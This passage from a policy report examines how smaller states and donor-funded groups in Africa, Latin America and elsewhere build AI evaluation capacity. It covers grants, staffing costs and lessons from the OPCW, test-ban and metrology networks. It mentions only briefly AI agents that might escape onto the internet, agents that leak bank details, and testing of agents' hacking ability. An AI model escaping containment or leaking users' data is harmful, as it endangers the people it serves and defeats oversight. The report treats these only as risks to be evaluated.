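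AI4D seems to have escaped the worst of this. Vota found only one line for digital work in FCDO's plans for 2026/27 to 2028/29, worth £70 million over the three years, and could not confirm that AI4D's money comes out of it. FCDO had spent about £6.5 million of its £53 million for AI4D by the April 2025 review. If it spent the rest evenly over the remaining four years, about £35 million would fall in those three, equal to half the digital line. That makes AI4D an obvious target if FCDO has to find further savings. But FCDO has since announced another AI programme, for scientific discovery, in *Launching AI for development science breakthroughs*, so it is still interested in AI even though it has lost interest in digital aid more generally.

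Aid cuts could also affect the laboratories indirectly. Vota points out that the deepest British cuts fall on country and regional programmes. RAIL's money for policy work comes from FCDO's office in Ghana, so a laboratory could keep its AI4D grant and still lose the additional British funding that made it less dependent on that grant.

AI4D lost USAID as a partner when the Trump administration dismantled the agency in 2025. FCDO reports that USAID had already agreed to help pay for a new AI4D computing project. An earlier AI4D leaflet names USAID among the funders of the second phase, while the programme's current page omits it. It is unknown how much USAID would have contributed.

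The idea of shared computing survived the cuts, and IDRC is now spending CAD 8.4 million over three years on computing for African researchers (IDRC's *Africa Compute Initiative*). The project held its first workshop by June 2026. It may be a smaller or later version of what USAID had agreed to support. Even so, the documented damage to AI4D is modest so far, and no public record shows that a laboratory closed because of the cuts. The greater risk comes in March 2029, when the British commitment ends and the usual replacements, Sweden and the United States, may not be available.

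### Other sponsors pay for training and adoption

Other governments have promised more money than AI4D has, but mostly to help people use AI. Italy and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) opened the AI Hub for Sustainable Development in Rome in June 2025. At a forum in Nairobi the following February, the hub announced 1.5 million hours on graphics processors for 130 African innovators, according to UNDP's *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact* (2026). Other announcements included a start-up programme, a €50 million investment fund and help with start-ups' cybersecurity.

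None of these created a body that tests AI systems, though the hub could support one with a small share of the computing time. A thousandth of the Italian allocation, 1,500 hours, would be enough for about 75 studies the size of Sunbird AI's work on speech recognition in Uganda.

The United Arab Emirates made the largest pledge, US$1 billion for AI projects in African countries, at the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025. The Standard quotes a Kenyan technology executive, Michael Michie, who hopes the money will go to computing power, cloud services and AI in the public sector. The pledge, as announced, is to finance projects, and there is no public sign that it has created a testing body. China's government has concentrated on training people, and in its AI capacity-building plan of September 2024 it promised ten workshops and seminars for developing countries by the end of 2025.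 Such workshops might teach officials to ask better questions about AI, but they do not create lasting institutions.

The UN-supported AI Capacity Development Network, launched in Geneva on 5 July 2026, works through existing institutions. It links AI centres on four continents and relies on contributions in kind, such as teaching and computing time. According to JKUAT, a Kenyan university and founding member, the network plans to work on training, ethics and model policies. Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, opened the university's AI centre in December 2025. The centre describes itself as the national AI hub, but its stated aims do not include testing AI models.

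Britain and Canada have also backed the AI Evidence Alliance for Social Impact, which will run experiments to test which AI tools improve people's lives in Africa and Asia. They announced it at about the same time as the Cape Town hub, with money from the charity Community Jameel and Google's philanthropic arm. The results may be more useful to a health ministry than knowing whether a model can hack a server. But two established research organisations, J-PAL and IDinsight, will carry out the work, so the alliance doesn't create a new evaluator in any smaller state. Google is also a frontier developer, so its philanthropic arm will be helping to fund research into whether AI products work.

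### Do universities make better hosts?

The best argument for putting a laboratory in a university is that universities outlast governments. Burkina Faso had two military coups in 2022, during CITADEL's first grant, and the laboratory is still operating. An office in a ministry might well have closed. A university can also teach a subject for decades after a grant ends, and its graduates may go on to work for regulators, banks and companies that need people who understand AI.

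If Kenya's next president closed the envoy's office, JKUAT's centre could employ the people who took part in the joint exercises. They would lose the government backing that qualified Kenya for the international network, but they could keep testing publicly available models.

The argument is stronger for the university than for the laboratory inside it. A university can survive for a century and still close a research group the month the group's grant ends. The group could also keep its name while its staff do whatever work pays, as happened at some Think Tank Initiative institutes.

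Critics of donor-funded research worry more about who chooses the subjects. AI4D provides some evidence for this concern. When Britain joined, the programme added education, climate change and disability, and FCDO admits that these took longer to organise because they differed from the earlier work with Sweden. In August 2025 IDRC and FCDO invited proposals on the social and economic effects of AI in Africa and gave researchers six weeks to respond (IDRC, *Call for concept notes*, 2025). A researcher who wanted to study AI agents that leak bank details would have had to fit the idea into that theme or look for money elsewhere.

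CITADEL's work may show a similar shift. One of its original aims was to demonstrate AI's risks systematically, so that governments and civil society would see the gaps in local rules. Its advertised research areas now include radiology support, automated property taxation and speech recognition in Burkina Faso's languages. Funders may have had nothing to do with the change, since Burkinabè hospitals and tax offices have good reasons to want these tools.

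However, funders seem to choose the broad subject and leave universities to choose the questions within it. The 2021 call let each university write its own research agenda around national or local priorities. Grantees told FCDO that its arrival had not greatly changed the programme's direction, though they may have been reluctant to criticise a funder. In Cape Town, Shock has said that AI safety research has paid too little attention to election disinformation, surveillance and jobs in Africa, priorities that differ from the British institute's.

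Testing AI models has rarely been one of those subjects, which probably explains why so few of the laboratories do it. Some already have what they need to start. For example, RAIL has recorded English speakers from across Ghana reading the same three scripts, and could use the recordings to check whether commercial speech recognition works equally well for all the speakers.

IDRC and FCDO could ask for such tests in the next round of grants and change how they pay for them. They might cover two evaluators' salaries in full for the first year and a smaller share each year after that, if the university put both posts in its own budget. Some universities would refuse, and the funders would then know which laboratories had no domestic support years before the grants ran out.

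## Research groups funded by philanthropy

Aid agencies have rarely asked African universities to study the dangers of advanced AI. Private donors do fund this work in smaller states, mostly by supporting groups of a few people who run courses and fellowships, publish research and talk to officials. These groups have no legal mandate, and most can't rely on a university to pay their staff. But their grants are often easier to trace than an institute's budget, because several donors publish what they give.

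### A few donors, mostly abroad

The largest donor is Coefficient Giving, an American organisation known as Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Most of the money it gives comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, called it "by far the leading grant maker in the space". All three belonged to ILINA, a Kenyan programme that trains Africans to work on AI risk. Another major donor is Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype and gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Much of the remaining money comes from regranting funds, which collect donations and let a few people choose the recipients. Many of these donors are close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money where it does the most good.

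Tallinn's 2025 round shows how few people decide on grants. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), twelve advisers assessed the applications. Advisers specified how much good another dollar to each group would do at each level of funding, and Tallinn specified in a similar way how much he valued deferring to each adviser. Software combined these judgments into a set of grants, which Tallinn could then adjust.

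This method should suit small groups, since the first $100,000 for a Kenyan programme can easily look better than the tenth $100,000 for an American one. The round's recommended grants totalled $34.33 million. A research group in Prague, a Czech non-profit, a hub in Singapore and ILINA together got about $1.5 million, or 4% of the total, while one American group, the AI Futures Project, got $2.0 million.

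The three advisers on the round's "Freedom Track" accounted for $689,000 of the $706,000 recommended for the Prague group, Alignment in Complex Systems. The six advisers on the main track accounted for the other $17,000. With three different advisers on the Freedom Track, the group might have received far less.

Other donors decide more informally. ILINA raised money for its 2026 fellowship on Manifund, a website where projects post proposals and donors choose among them. One supporter, who knew the founder's earlier work, described the decision as "betting on the founder" (Manifund's *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*). Deciding this way is quick and avoids a lot of paperwork, but it favours people who know the donors, and few people in Nairobi or Buenos Aires know them.

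The money also often passes through a foreign charity. ILINA's comes through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative in California, and the donation page *Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (RCG)* describes a Spanish-language observatory as a project of a charitable trust in Maryland. These charities, known as fiscal sponsors, handle donations for groups that lack charitable status of their own. One group in Cape Town budgeted 8% of the cost of a fellowship for this service. The arrangement is practical, but it means a group's bank account can be on a different continent from its staff.

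### Eight groups and their grants

| Group | Start | Grants with known sums | Largest known funder | People and work | Link to the state at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILINA, Kenya | By 2023 | $369,000 in 2025 | Jaan Tallinn | Fellowships; papers on AI governance | Informal contact with the technology envoy |
| AI Safety South Africa | — | $117,000 and $134,000; $130,000 for a fellowship, part of it pledged | British government, 35% | At least five staff; courses, a fellowship, research on evaluations | Partner at a public university |
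| AI Safety East Africa | — | — | — | Volunteers; 40 people trained | — |
| AI Safety Argentina | — | $77,000 | Open Philanthropy | Two organisers; six-month student scholarships | Host is a public university |
| Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG), Spain and Latin America | February 2023 | $212,510 and $110,000 | Open Philanthropy | Seven people at the start; reports and policy advice | Chapter for Argentina's disaster planners |
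| Alignment in Complex Systems, Czech Republic | — | $706,000 in 2025, $306,000 of it conditional | Jaan Tallinn | — | — |
| Singapore AI Safety Hub | — | $336,000 in 2025, $36,000 of it conditional | Jaan Tallinn | — | — |
| FABRIC, Czech Republic | — | $582,000; $85,000 in 2025, $75,000 of it conditional | Open Philanthropy, 87% | — | — |

A dash marks a detail missing from the comparison, though the group may well publish it elsewhere. The percentages are shares of the listed grants, so they could change a lot if a group has other income. Groups with listed sums from only one funder have no percentage, because it would always be 100%. The 2025 sums are recommendations, and the fund warned that it might not finalise all of them.

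None of the grants in the table comes from the recipient's own government. This is most striking in Singapore, where the state pays for the official AI Safety Institute but the independent hub has relied at least partly on an Estonian donor. Home states that do contribute do so indirectly, through universities. Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Argentina* describes a programme that paired students with established researchers at the University of Buenos Aires. Those researchers presumably already had salaries, which would explain how $77,000 could pay for a whole programme.

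AI Safety South Africa has the widest mix of funders. Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* lists $117,000 from Open Philanthropy for general costs and $134,000 from Britain's AI Security Institute for research on evaluating AI models. The fellowship had separate funding, including $30,000 from a regranting fund and a $100,000 pledge from the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that studies how AI systems can work well with each other and with people. The group's founder, Leo Hyams, led a team of four that completed four paid tasks for the British institute.

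The Cape Town group therefore does work closer to that of an AI safety institute than most of the aid-funded university laboratories do. It has some of the skills South Africa would need for its own institute, but its known customer for this work is the British government.

### How a food security project became an AI project

ORCG has the fullest public record of the eight, and it shows how donors can change a group without giving it instructions. When Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, as it was first called, introduced its team, it had five staff, a research affiliate and an intern, most of them from Colombia and Mexico. It had enough money for three months, which it planned to spend on a report about feeding people after a nuclear war, when soot could block sunlight and ruin harvests. Work on pandemics and on AI regulation in Spain would have to wait for more funding.

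The group had a productive start. *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG) Recap 2023* (JorgeTorresC, Ulloa and colleagues, 2023) lists four reports and four academic papers in nine months. The group also wrote a chapter on extreme food crises for Argentina's disaster planning, which a government commission included in its working manual. The manual is not adopted policy, but few groups this young have work in any government document.

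Larger grants for AI followed. Open Philanthropy gave $110,000 for policy research and diplomacy in the EU and Latin America (Open Philanthropy's *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales AI Policy Work*). In October 2024 it awarded $212,510 over two years for a website about AI risks (Good Ventures' *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales* (2024)). That is about $106,000 a year, almost exactly what the Montreal Protocol's fund plans to spend on one country's ozone unit. Longview Philanthropy, another donor, supported work on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

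By the end of 2024 the group had money for its AI work through 2025 but not for everything else, according to its yearly review on Manifund. ORCG later made an emergency appeal, saying it might end all its work outside AI, including a campaign on food security in Brazil and biosecurity training in Mexico, unless it raised at least $55,000 within a month. It is unclear whether ORCG raised the money.

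ORCG's donors funded the item on its list that interested them most. There is no sign that anyone told the group to stop studying food, and its staff were sincere about AI from the beginning. The outcome is still what resource dependence theory predicts, and it resembles the case of the Lebanese charity whose projects followed the aid agencies' changing themes. It also put ORCG's food work at risk, although that work had produced the group's best-documented effect on a government.

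Donors who expect AI to advance quickly have good reason to put it ahead of nuclear winter, and ORCG argued in its appeal that AI was making nuclear and biological risks worse. A group with one well-funded programme may also last longer than a group with four poorly funded ones. But the decision about which programme to fund was largely made outside Bogotá, Mexico City and Madrid.

### When the main grant ends

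The funds themselves can close or be replaced. Benjamin Sturgeon, now strategic director of AI Safety South Africa, once received a four-month salary from the Long-Term Future Fund to do research and organise reading groups and hackathons in the country (Longterm Wiki (2026)). A new fund with a different scope and team has since replaced the Long-Term Future Fund, and Longview is closing its Emerging Challenges Fund, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*. A group that has spent two years building a relationship with one grantmaker may have to start again with another.

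The field as a whole is not short of money. Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety team made $40 million in grants in 2024 and expected to make more than $130 million in 2025, according to a job advertisement reposted by Great Kenyan Jobs (*Technical AI Safety Grantmaker job at Open Philanthropy*, 2025). The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026. So a small group is more likely to lose its grant because a donor's preferences changed than because the donor ran out of money.

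Open Philanthropy, the main donor to the Czech non-profit FABRIC, ended its support with a $582,000 "exit grant" meant to cover about one year of operations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 recommendation of $85,000 would cover less than two months at that rate, and $75,000 of it was a matching pledge that Jaan Tallinn would pay only if others donated too. Unless FABRIC had other income, it would have had to shrink or close once the exit grant ran out.

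Matching pledges are meant to make groups less dependent on Tallinn. The Prague group's recommendation included $306,000 of them. The fund offers different matching rates, so to claim the full amount, the group could need $102,000 in outside donations if Tallinn gives three dollars for each outside dollar, or $612,000 if he gives fifty cents. The incentive makes sense in San Francisco, where many people might donate to AI safety. In a smaller state, the outside donor is probably another member of the same small circle of funders, so the group gains a second source of money but not much local support.

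An invented group shows why the end of a grant does damage even if a replacement comes. Suppose five people each cost $3,500 a month, and rent, software and the fiscal sponsor's fee add $2,500, for a total of $20,000. The main donor pays $14,000 of this. A second donor pays $6,000 for a project on chatbots in local languages. The group has saved $42,000. When the main grant ends, the time it has left is:

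months left = savings ÷ (monthly costs − remaining monthly income)

| Staff kept | Monthly costs | Monthly shortfall | Months left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $20,000 | $14,000 | 3 |
| 3 | $13,000 | $7,000 | 6 |
| 2 | $9,500 | $3,500 | 12 |

If a new donor takes nine months to decide and pay, the director has to dismiss three of the five people immediately for the money to last. If the director keeps everyone for two months in the hope of good news, only $14,000 is left, which would support two people for four more months. The group would then close three months before the new grant arrived. These figures leave out notice pay, which would make the money run out sooner.

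The two people who stay will probably be those working on the chatbot project, because it is funded. So even if the new donor replaces the whole $14,000 a month, the group will restart with a different specialty and three inexperienced staff. An exit grant of $168,000, equal to a year of the main donor's share, could have kept all five for fifteen months, long enough to wait for the decision.

Some donors try to shorten the wait for funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund makes early payments, called speculation grants, while a round is still going on, and it awarded ILINA $210,000 of its $369,000 this way. It is less clear what a volunteer group could do while it waits. Manifund's *AI Safety East Africa (AISEA)* describes a team that couldn't afford to continue its students' promising projects and wanted money partly to reduce burnout.

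### Where the trained people go

These groups claim trained people as their main result. AI Safety East Africa taught 40 learners from six countries, and 22 finished. AI Safety South Africa ran two introductory courses with more than 100 participants each. Hyams reports helping at least ten people make major decisions to move into AI safety. These numbers are small, but ten specialists might make a noticeable difference in a country that has none.

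A results report on Manifund for Condor Camp, a training camp with South African participants, gives percentages of a group of about 25, which can make the results look more solid than they are. The 8% who took part in evaluations for the British institute were two people. Six others started the first AI safety groups at two South African universities, which may matter more in the long run because student groups can keep recruiting without a large grant.

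ILINA told donors in a proposal that it had a good record of getting Africans into top fellowships and leading AI governance organisations, but the proposal gave no figures. Whether this record would be a success or a loss for Kenya depends on where those organisations are. The benefit to Cape Town is similarly unclear. Of the people Hyams mentions, one became a software engineer at BlueDot Impact, a London organisation that runs AI safety courses, and another became a fellow at MATS, a research programme based in Berkeley, but Hyams doesn't say where either now lives.

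General evidence suggests that many researchers will leave. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate that 42% of top-tier AI researchers move abroad, and points to the higher salaries and better resources at large companies in rich countries. But that estimate covers elite researchers from all countries, including rich ones, so it is a poor guide to what a new graduate in Nairobi will do.

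Researchers who take fellowships abroad don't necessarily emigrate. Agustín Martinez Suñé, one of the two organisers in Buenos Aires, was a 2024 fellow of PIBBSS, a foreign research programme that held some of its events in London. During the fellowship, he worked on ways to give measurable safety guarantees for systems that combine language models with automated planning. Argentina benefited if he took these methods back to his students, but the Buenos Aires programme lost one of its two organisers if he stayed away.

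Researchers can also leave a group and keep working on its subject. Sumaya Nur Adan, who wrote the 2023 paper with Abungu and Malonza, later led the study of who controls AI evaluation in Africa, as a member of the Centre for AI Security and Access. The centre was recommended for $325,000 in Tallinn's 2025 round, so a researcher can change employers and still depend on the same donor.

Cape Town's fellowship tries to reverse the flow of researchers abroad. It brought people from around the world to South Africa for three months in early 2026, at about $20,500 each. The organisers chose the city partly because it is cheaper than London or California and partly because some researchers struggle to get British or American visas. More than 1,000 people applied when the organisers had money for six places and hoped for up to fifteen. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship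 Draws to a Successful Close* lists further support from Tallinn's fund and free computing from the American company Lambda. Africans who got a place could meet leading researchers without emigrating. But most of the visitors presumably went home afterwards, and a three-month stipend doesn't give them a reason to settle.

Local jobs for graduates seem to be missing. ILINA asked for stipends of $12,000 per fellow to match other AI risk fellowships. That helps it compete for good applicants, but a Kenyan who finishes the fellowship has no publicly funded government laboratory to apply to. Donors who worry about emigration could pay for fewer courses and more permanent posts. They could also ask each group how many of its graduates still work in their own country two years later. Neither ILINA nor AI Safety South Africa gave that figure in its Manifund proposal.

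### Cheap influence or imported priorities?

Supporters of these grants argue that small sums achieve a lot where few other people advise the government on AI. For example, ORCG was working with the OECD delegations of Spain, Colombia, Chile and Costa Rica on plans for emerging risks, and estimated in its funding appeal that $60,000 would be enough to continue. That is $15,000 per country, about what an international consultancy charges for a few days' work.

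Small groups can get access to policymakers. ILINA's Michelle Malonza co-moderated the February 2026 discussion in which Kenya's technology envoy took part (Digital Watch). In 2023 ORCG told a donor on Manifund that it was in touch with a member of the European Parliament and with an official who would oversee talks on the EU's AI Act while Spain chaired them. But reaching policymakers is much easier than changing their decisions, and apart from the Argentine manual, neither group documents such a change in these accounts.

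It also matters whether the governments they advise can affect advanced AI. Abungu and colleagues think some can, because companies might train powerful models in data centres in the Global South, hire workers there to rate models' answers, or release open models that local developers could make more dangerous. Developing countries have also shaped treaties before, including on climate change and on patents for medicines. These points are reasonable, but the paper's main examples are India and Singapore, and most of its technical arguments depend on a country having large data centres or strong developers. The treaty argument is probably the strongest for Kenya or Argentina, since negotiating a treaty takes a vote and good advisers more than computers.

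Critics reply that the donors' questions come first. Okolo and Raji argue that Western countries and companies dominate AI governance and sideline other countries' priorities. They describe the African Union's 2024 AI strategy, which sorts risks into four kinds:

- environmental damage
- failures of AI systems, such as bias and misuse of data
- structural harm, such as unemployment
- threats to African values, including the loss of local knowledge

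None of the four is mainly about AI escaping human control or helping someone make a biological weapon.

ILINA's list of research topics for its 2025 fellows is quite different. It includes preventing AI-assisted biological attacks and how to get governments in the Global South "to be more concerned about the existential risks" of advanced AI (ILINA (2025)). A fellow who takes the second topic starts by assuming that these governments should be more concerned. An open question would be how concerned they should be, given everything else they have to deal with.

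In reply to critics, Abungu and colleagues accept that developing countries need AI rules to protect their own people in any case, but say they chose to study global catastrophe because others had ignored these countries' part in it. They consider the idea that only America, China and Europe matter to be the imported one. They also note in a footnote that Open Philanthropy, in a hiring round, preferred candidates who specialised in those places and Britain. The criticism is mild, but it is some evidence of independence, because few small groups criticise their field's largest donor in print.

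ORCG gives a different answer in its Spanish-language theory of change. It argues that most global catastrophes can begin anywhere and that no country can protect all of humanity, so each government should be ready to protect its own citizens. This is a good argument for preparing for pandemics or crop failure, where a ministry can watch for outbreaks or store food. It works less well for advanced AI, because it is much less clear what a country like Guatemala could do to prepare.

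The criticism is more persuasive about what donors keep funding than about what the groups believe. African researchers can come to worry about AI on their own, and it would be patronising to assume that those who do must have borrowed the idea. But a researcher who worries equally about biological weapons and automated welfare decisions will find it much easier to get a second grant for work on biological weapons.

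AI Safety South Africa ran the Cape Town fellowship and wanted it to help shape an African research agenda. But the Cooperative AI Foundation set the research direction, and most fellows were to study the foundation's subjects, such as how groups of AI agents interact. Donors could pay for other topics under a "wildcard" option. The South African group therefore had more control over the logistics than over the research questions. The designers of the African language tests were in roughly the opposite position, with more control over their questions but a need to borrow computers.

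Having more funders would protect a research group's independence more than better intentions would. AI Safety South Africa could lose any one of its known grants and still keep most of its known funding, which gives it some freedom to publish a finding that a donor dislikes. Money from the South African government would diversify its funding further, but it carries the risk to independence that led many Latin American research institutes to avoid government money. For a small research group, several foreign donors with different interests may be safer than a single domestic one.

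## What a global oversight network can ask of smaller states

Governments have begun to ask for a worldwide system of AI oversight, which would have to include countries whose evaluators are a few people on foreign grants or in one envoy's office. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks companies to adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release. By 21 September, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission had signed it. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries a day later.

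Kenya, Singapore and South Africa were among the first signatories. So were half of the international network's ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, Kenya and Singapore. The United States and China, which host most frontier developers, had not signed by 22 September, nor had Britain, France, Japan or India.

The signatories want testing to be mandatory, but none of them promised a law requiring it. They also want governments to ensure that countries in every region have access to "scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation". This could mean a laboratory in every country, or access to reliable results from laboratories elsewhere, much as most countries rely partly on other countries' satellites for weather forecasts instead of launching their own.

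In November nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a second text, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Sierra Leone was the only African signatory. The companies agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate" and in line with existing arrangements, so a country that lacks access to unreleased models does not gain it. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the French safety group CeSIA thought the declaration was too weak. But the signatories agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format and create a public repository. If they do, countries with no laboratory will probably gain more from these than from the promises about access.

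### Four jobs a member could do

The two texts group together several kinds of work that need very different institutions. The staff numbers here are rough estimates, except for the first, which is based on the size of the established institutes.

| Job | Staff | Computing | Model access | Legal power | Can a weakly rooted body do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test models before release | 20 or more specialists | Secure and expensive | Unreleased models | Power to demand access, or the developer's consent | No |
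| Check behaviour in local languages and settings | Three to five, plus native speakers | A rented computer | Released models | None for public chatbots; a right to inspect government systems | Yes, but it may not last |
| Report incidents | One or two | Almost none | None | A duty on companies or agencies to report | Yes, inside an existing office |
| Lend legitimacy to shared rules | One or two diplomats | None | None | Authority to sign | Yes, but it may mean little |

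Testing models before release is the hardest job, and few smaller states need to do it themselves. A model's ability to find software flaws is much the same in Nairobi as in London, so a second test in Nairobi would mainly serve as a check on the first. A small body would also have to keep the developer's secrets, contain AI agents that might escape onto the internet, and persuade a foreign company to give it access to the model.

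Even access to released models can end suddenly. In June 2026 an American export-control decision led Anthropic to switch off two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A Dutch state secretary confirmed to parliament that Dutch and other European users had lost access without any European say (Aerdts, 2026). A Kenyan evaluator halfway through a test would have had no more warning than those users. Evaluators in smaller states would be safer if they also tested models that anyone can download, since nobody can switch off a copy they already hold.

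Checking how models behave locally suits smaller states much better because they have knowledge that the large institutes lack, as with Kenya's fraud tasks. A team on a short grant could do this once, but companies replace their models every few months, so last year's Kiswahili results are a poor guide to this year's chatbot. A small permanent staff would therefore suit the job better than a large temporary one.

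A government's own AI systems are harder to check than a public chatbot, because the evaluator needs access to the data and the code. In India, the state of Telangana used software to match people's records across welfare schemes. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) reports that Amnesty International tried to audit the software but could not get access and had to publish its method instead. A national body with a legal right to inspect such systems would have an advantage over a much richer foreign body.

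Incident reporting is probably the best first job for a weak body, since many countries already have an office that could do it. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* counts 39 African countries with laws on cybersecurity or cybercrime, and some have teams that respond to computer attacks. Schwab and colleagues surveyed twenty jurisdictions and found that duties to report AI incidents also mostly use channels that governments built for other purposes.

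These borrowed channels miss some important events. A cybersecurity team would hear about a hacked bank but perhaps not about a chatbot that gave thousands of patients the wrong dose. Schwab and colleagues found no duty to report near misses and no way to combine related incidents that are each too small to count. A country that reports nothing may have had no incidents, or may have nobody looking for them. The network could ask each member for a yearly report even when the count is zero, as the ozone treaty does for chemicals. A missed deadline would then be an early sign that an office had stopped working.

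A smaller state can lend legitimacy to shared rules by agreeing to them, so that they reflect more than the wishes of a few rich countries. Any government can do this quickly, but its agreement means more if it helped write the rules and could have refused them. Although eleven countries from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its 2024 treaty on AI, none was African. Schwab and colleagues note that Ghana and Cameroon joined the committee as observers only in 2025, after the text was final.

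### What five evaluators would cost

A unit that did the second and third jobs well, with some testing of released AI agents, might need five people: a director who also deals with other governments, two engineers, a language specialist and someone to handle security and incident reports.

Pay might range from roughly $42,000 to $82,000 per person a year. The low figure is based on the $3,500 a month that a small research group might spend on each person. The high figure scales up the cost of the Cape Town fellowship, which was about $20,500 per person for three months and may cover more than pay. Neither is a civil service salary, so a real unit would have to use its own government's pay scale.

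The computing cost depends mostly on how many agents the unit puts through hacking tests. The network's July 2025 hacking tests could use almost three billion tokens per agent, which would cost about $6,000 if the developer charges $2 per million tokens and about $30,000 if it charges $10. Testing six agents a year would cost between $36,000 and $179,000, or less if the agents finished early.

Language tests need people more than computers. Putting the 699 prompts from the February 2025 exercise to six models gives 4,194 answers. If two native speakers each spend five minutes on every answer, the work takes about 700 hours. The five-minute figure is an assumption, as are the remaining prices.

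| Yearly cost | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Five staff | $210,000 | $410,000 |
| Hacking tests on six agents | $36,000 | $179,000 |
| 1,000 hours on a rented server, at $20 or $40 an hour | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| 700 hours of labelling, at $10 or $20 an hour | $7,000 | $14,000 |
| Office, security, travel and audit | $60,000 | $120,000 |
| Total | $333,000 | $763,000 |

The unit would cost three to seven times as much as an ozone unit, but less than a tenth of the US$10 million that CSIS gave as a typical institute's budget. Pay makes up more than half of the total in both columns. The range would be too low if the engineers could get jobs at AI companies. Paying two of them $250,000 each would raise the higher total to about $1.1 million.

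Most governments could afford this budget, so a unit's survival would depend on whether any ministry wanted it. The budget would not buy access to unreleased models, because developers don't sell that access to evaluators at a listed price.

### How three older networks treat weak members

Other international networks have had to decide how to treat members that can't do the work. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) runs the network whose work is closest to AI testing. It sends samples from inspections and suspected attacks to laboratories in its member states.

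The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) sets out the conditions a laboratory must meet for this role. The laboratory needs accreditation to an international quality standard and must have taken part in at least three of the last five official proficiency tests. It also needs three As, or two As and a B, in its three most recent tests. After that, it normally has to take a test every year. If it fails, the OPCW can suspend it or withdraw its status, and in both cases stops sending it real samples.

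In March 2026 the OPCW had 29 designated laboratories in 24 countries. Four of the laboratories were suspended, presumably the only four with a C or a D in their recent ratings, which are in India, Japan, Poland and Romania. Japan's laboratory belongs to its army, and India's other laboratory passed easily, so wealth alone doesn't determine which laboratories fail. Brazil, Iran and Pakistan all have laboratories in good standing.

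The network of designated laboratories grew for several years but has shrunk slightly since 2024. OPCW (2019) reported 22 laboratories in 18 countries, with four suspensions, and OPCW (2024) reported 30 in 25. The treaty has 193 member states, so roughly seven in eight have no designated laboratory, and no African country has one on the March 2026 list. Countries without one are still full members that vote, declare their chemicals and can ask for an investigation, but they rely on other countries' laboratories for chemical analysis.

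OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* describes two forms of help: an easier entry test, and a programme that pairs weaker laboratories with stronger ones and lets them exchange staff. Algeria's forensic institute agreed in May 2023 to work with a German military laboratory, according to Diplomat Magazine. Nearly three years later, Algeria was not on the list of designated laboratories. This doesn't prove the effort failed, since the OPCW tells applicants that the process takes sustained expertise and long-term investment. Governments seem to pay their own laboratories' running costs, and many of them wanted a chemical defence laboratory anyway.

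The network that detects nuclear explosions requires much less of its weaker members. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 provides for 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories around the world. The stations record tremors, underwater sound, very low-frequency sound in the air and radioactive particles, and send the data to a centre in Vienna. The treaty organisation pays to build and run most of the stations. The main exception is the 120 auxiliary earthquake stations, whose host countries pay most of the running costs.

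Kenya hosts two of these stations, one for tremors and one for low-frequency sound. It doesn't need a team of nuclear weapons experts to host them, because staff in Vienna check that the equipment meets the required standard and do the first analysis of the data. Member states can then examine the data themselves. The treaty has never entered into force, yet most of the stations are working. So a monitoring network can operate without full agreement among the great powers, as long as enough of them keep paying.

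National metrology institutes, which maintain each country's standards for mass, length, time and other quantities, offer a third model. In 1999 the directors of institutes from 38 countries signed an arrangement to recognise one another's measurements. An institute applies separately for recognition of each kind of measurement it can make, such as measuring a one-kilogram weight to a stated accuracy. Experts from other institutes review the claim, and groups of institutes measure the same object to see whether their results agree. A public database lists more than 20,000 approved capabilities. An institute that can't support one of its claims loses only that entry.

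| Network | Who pays | How it checks quality | What happens to weak members |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW laboratories | Mostly the host government, it seems | Regular graded tests | Suspended from analysing samples; the country stays a member |
| Test-ban stations | Mostly the treaty organisation | Certification and remote checks of data | The organisation repairs or upgrades the station |
| Metrology institutes | The host government | Peer review and shared measurements | They lose recognition for one measurement at a time |

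All three networks separate membership from the right to do a particular technical job. The AI network, by contrast, has a single list of ten members, which puts Kenya beside Britain without showing what either can do. This avoids giving offence, but outsiders can't tell whose results to rely on, and a small member gets no credit for what it does well.

The metrology model seems the best fit for smaller states. Kenya could earn recognition for one task, testing fraud in Kiswahili, which would be more useful than a general title it couldn't live up to. It would also give the Kenyan team something to show the finance ministry.

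The AI network could also borrow the OPCW's tests by giving every evaluator the same model with several hidden flaws, then grading how many each one found and how clearly they reported them. This would be worthwhile because even three experienced institutes got different scores for the same model on the same test in the 2024 pilot exercise. The grades would go out of date faster than in chemistry, because an evaluator who could find flaws in a chatbot might miss them in an agent a year later.

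### One institute each, or one between many?

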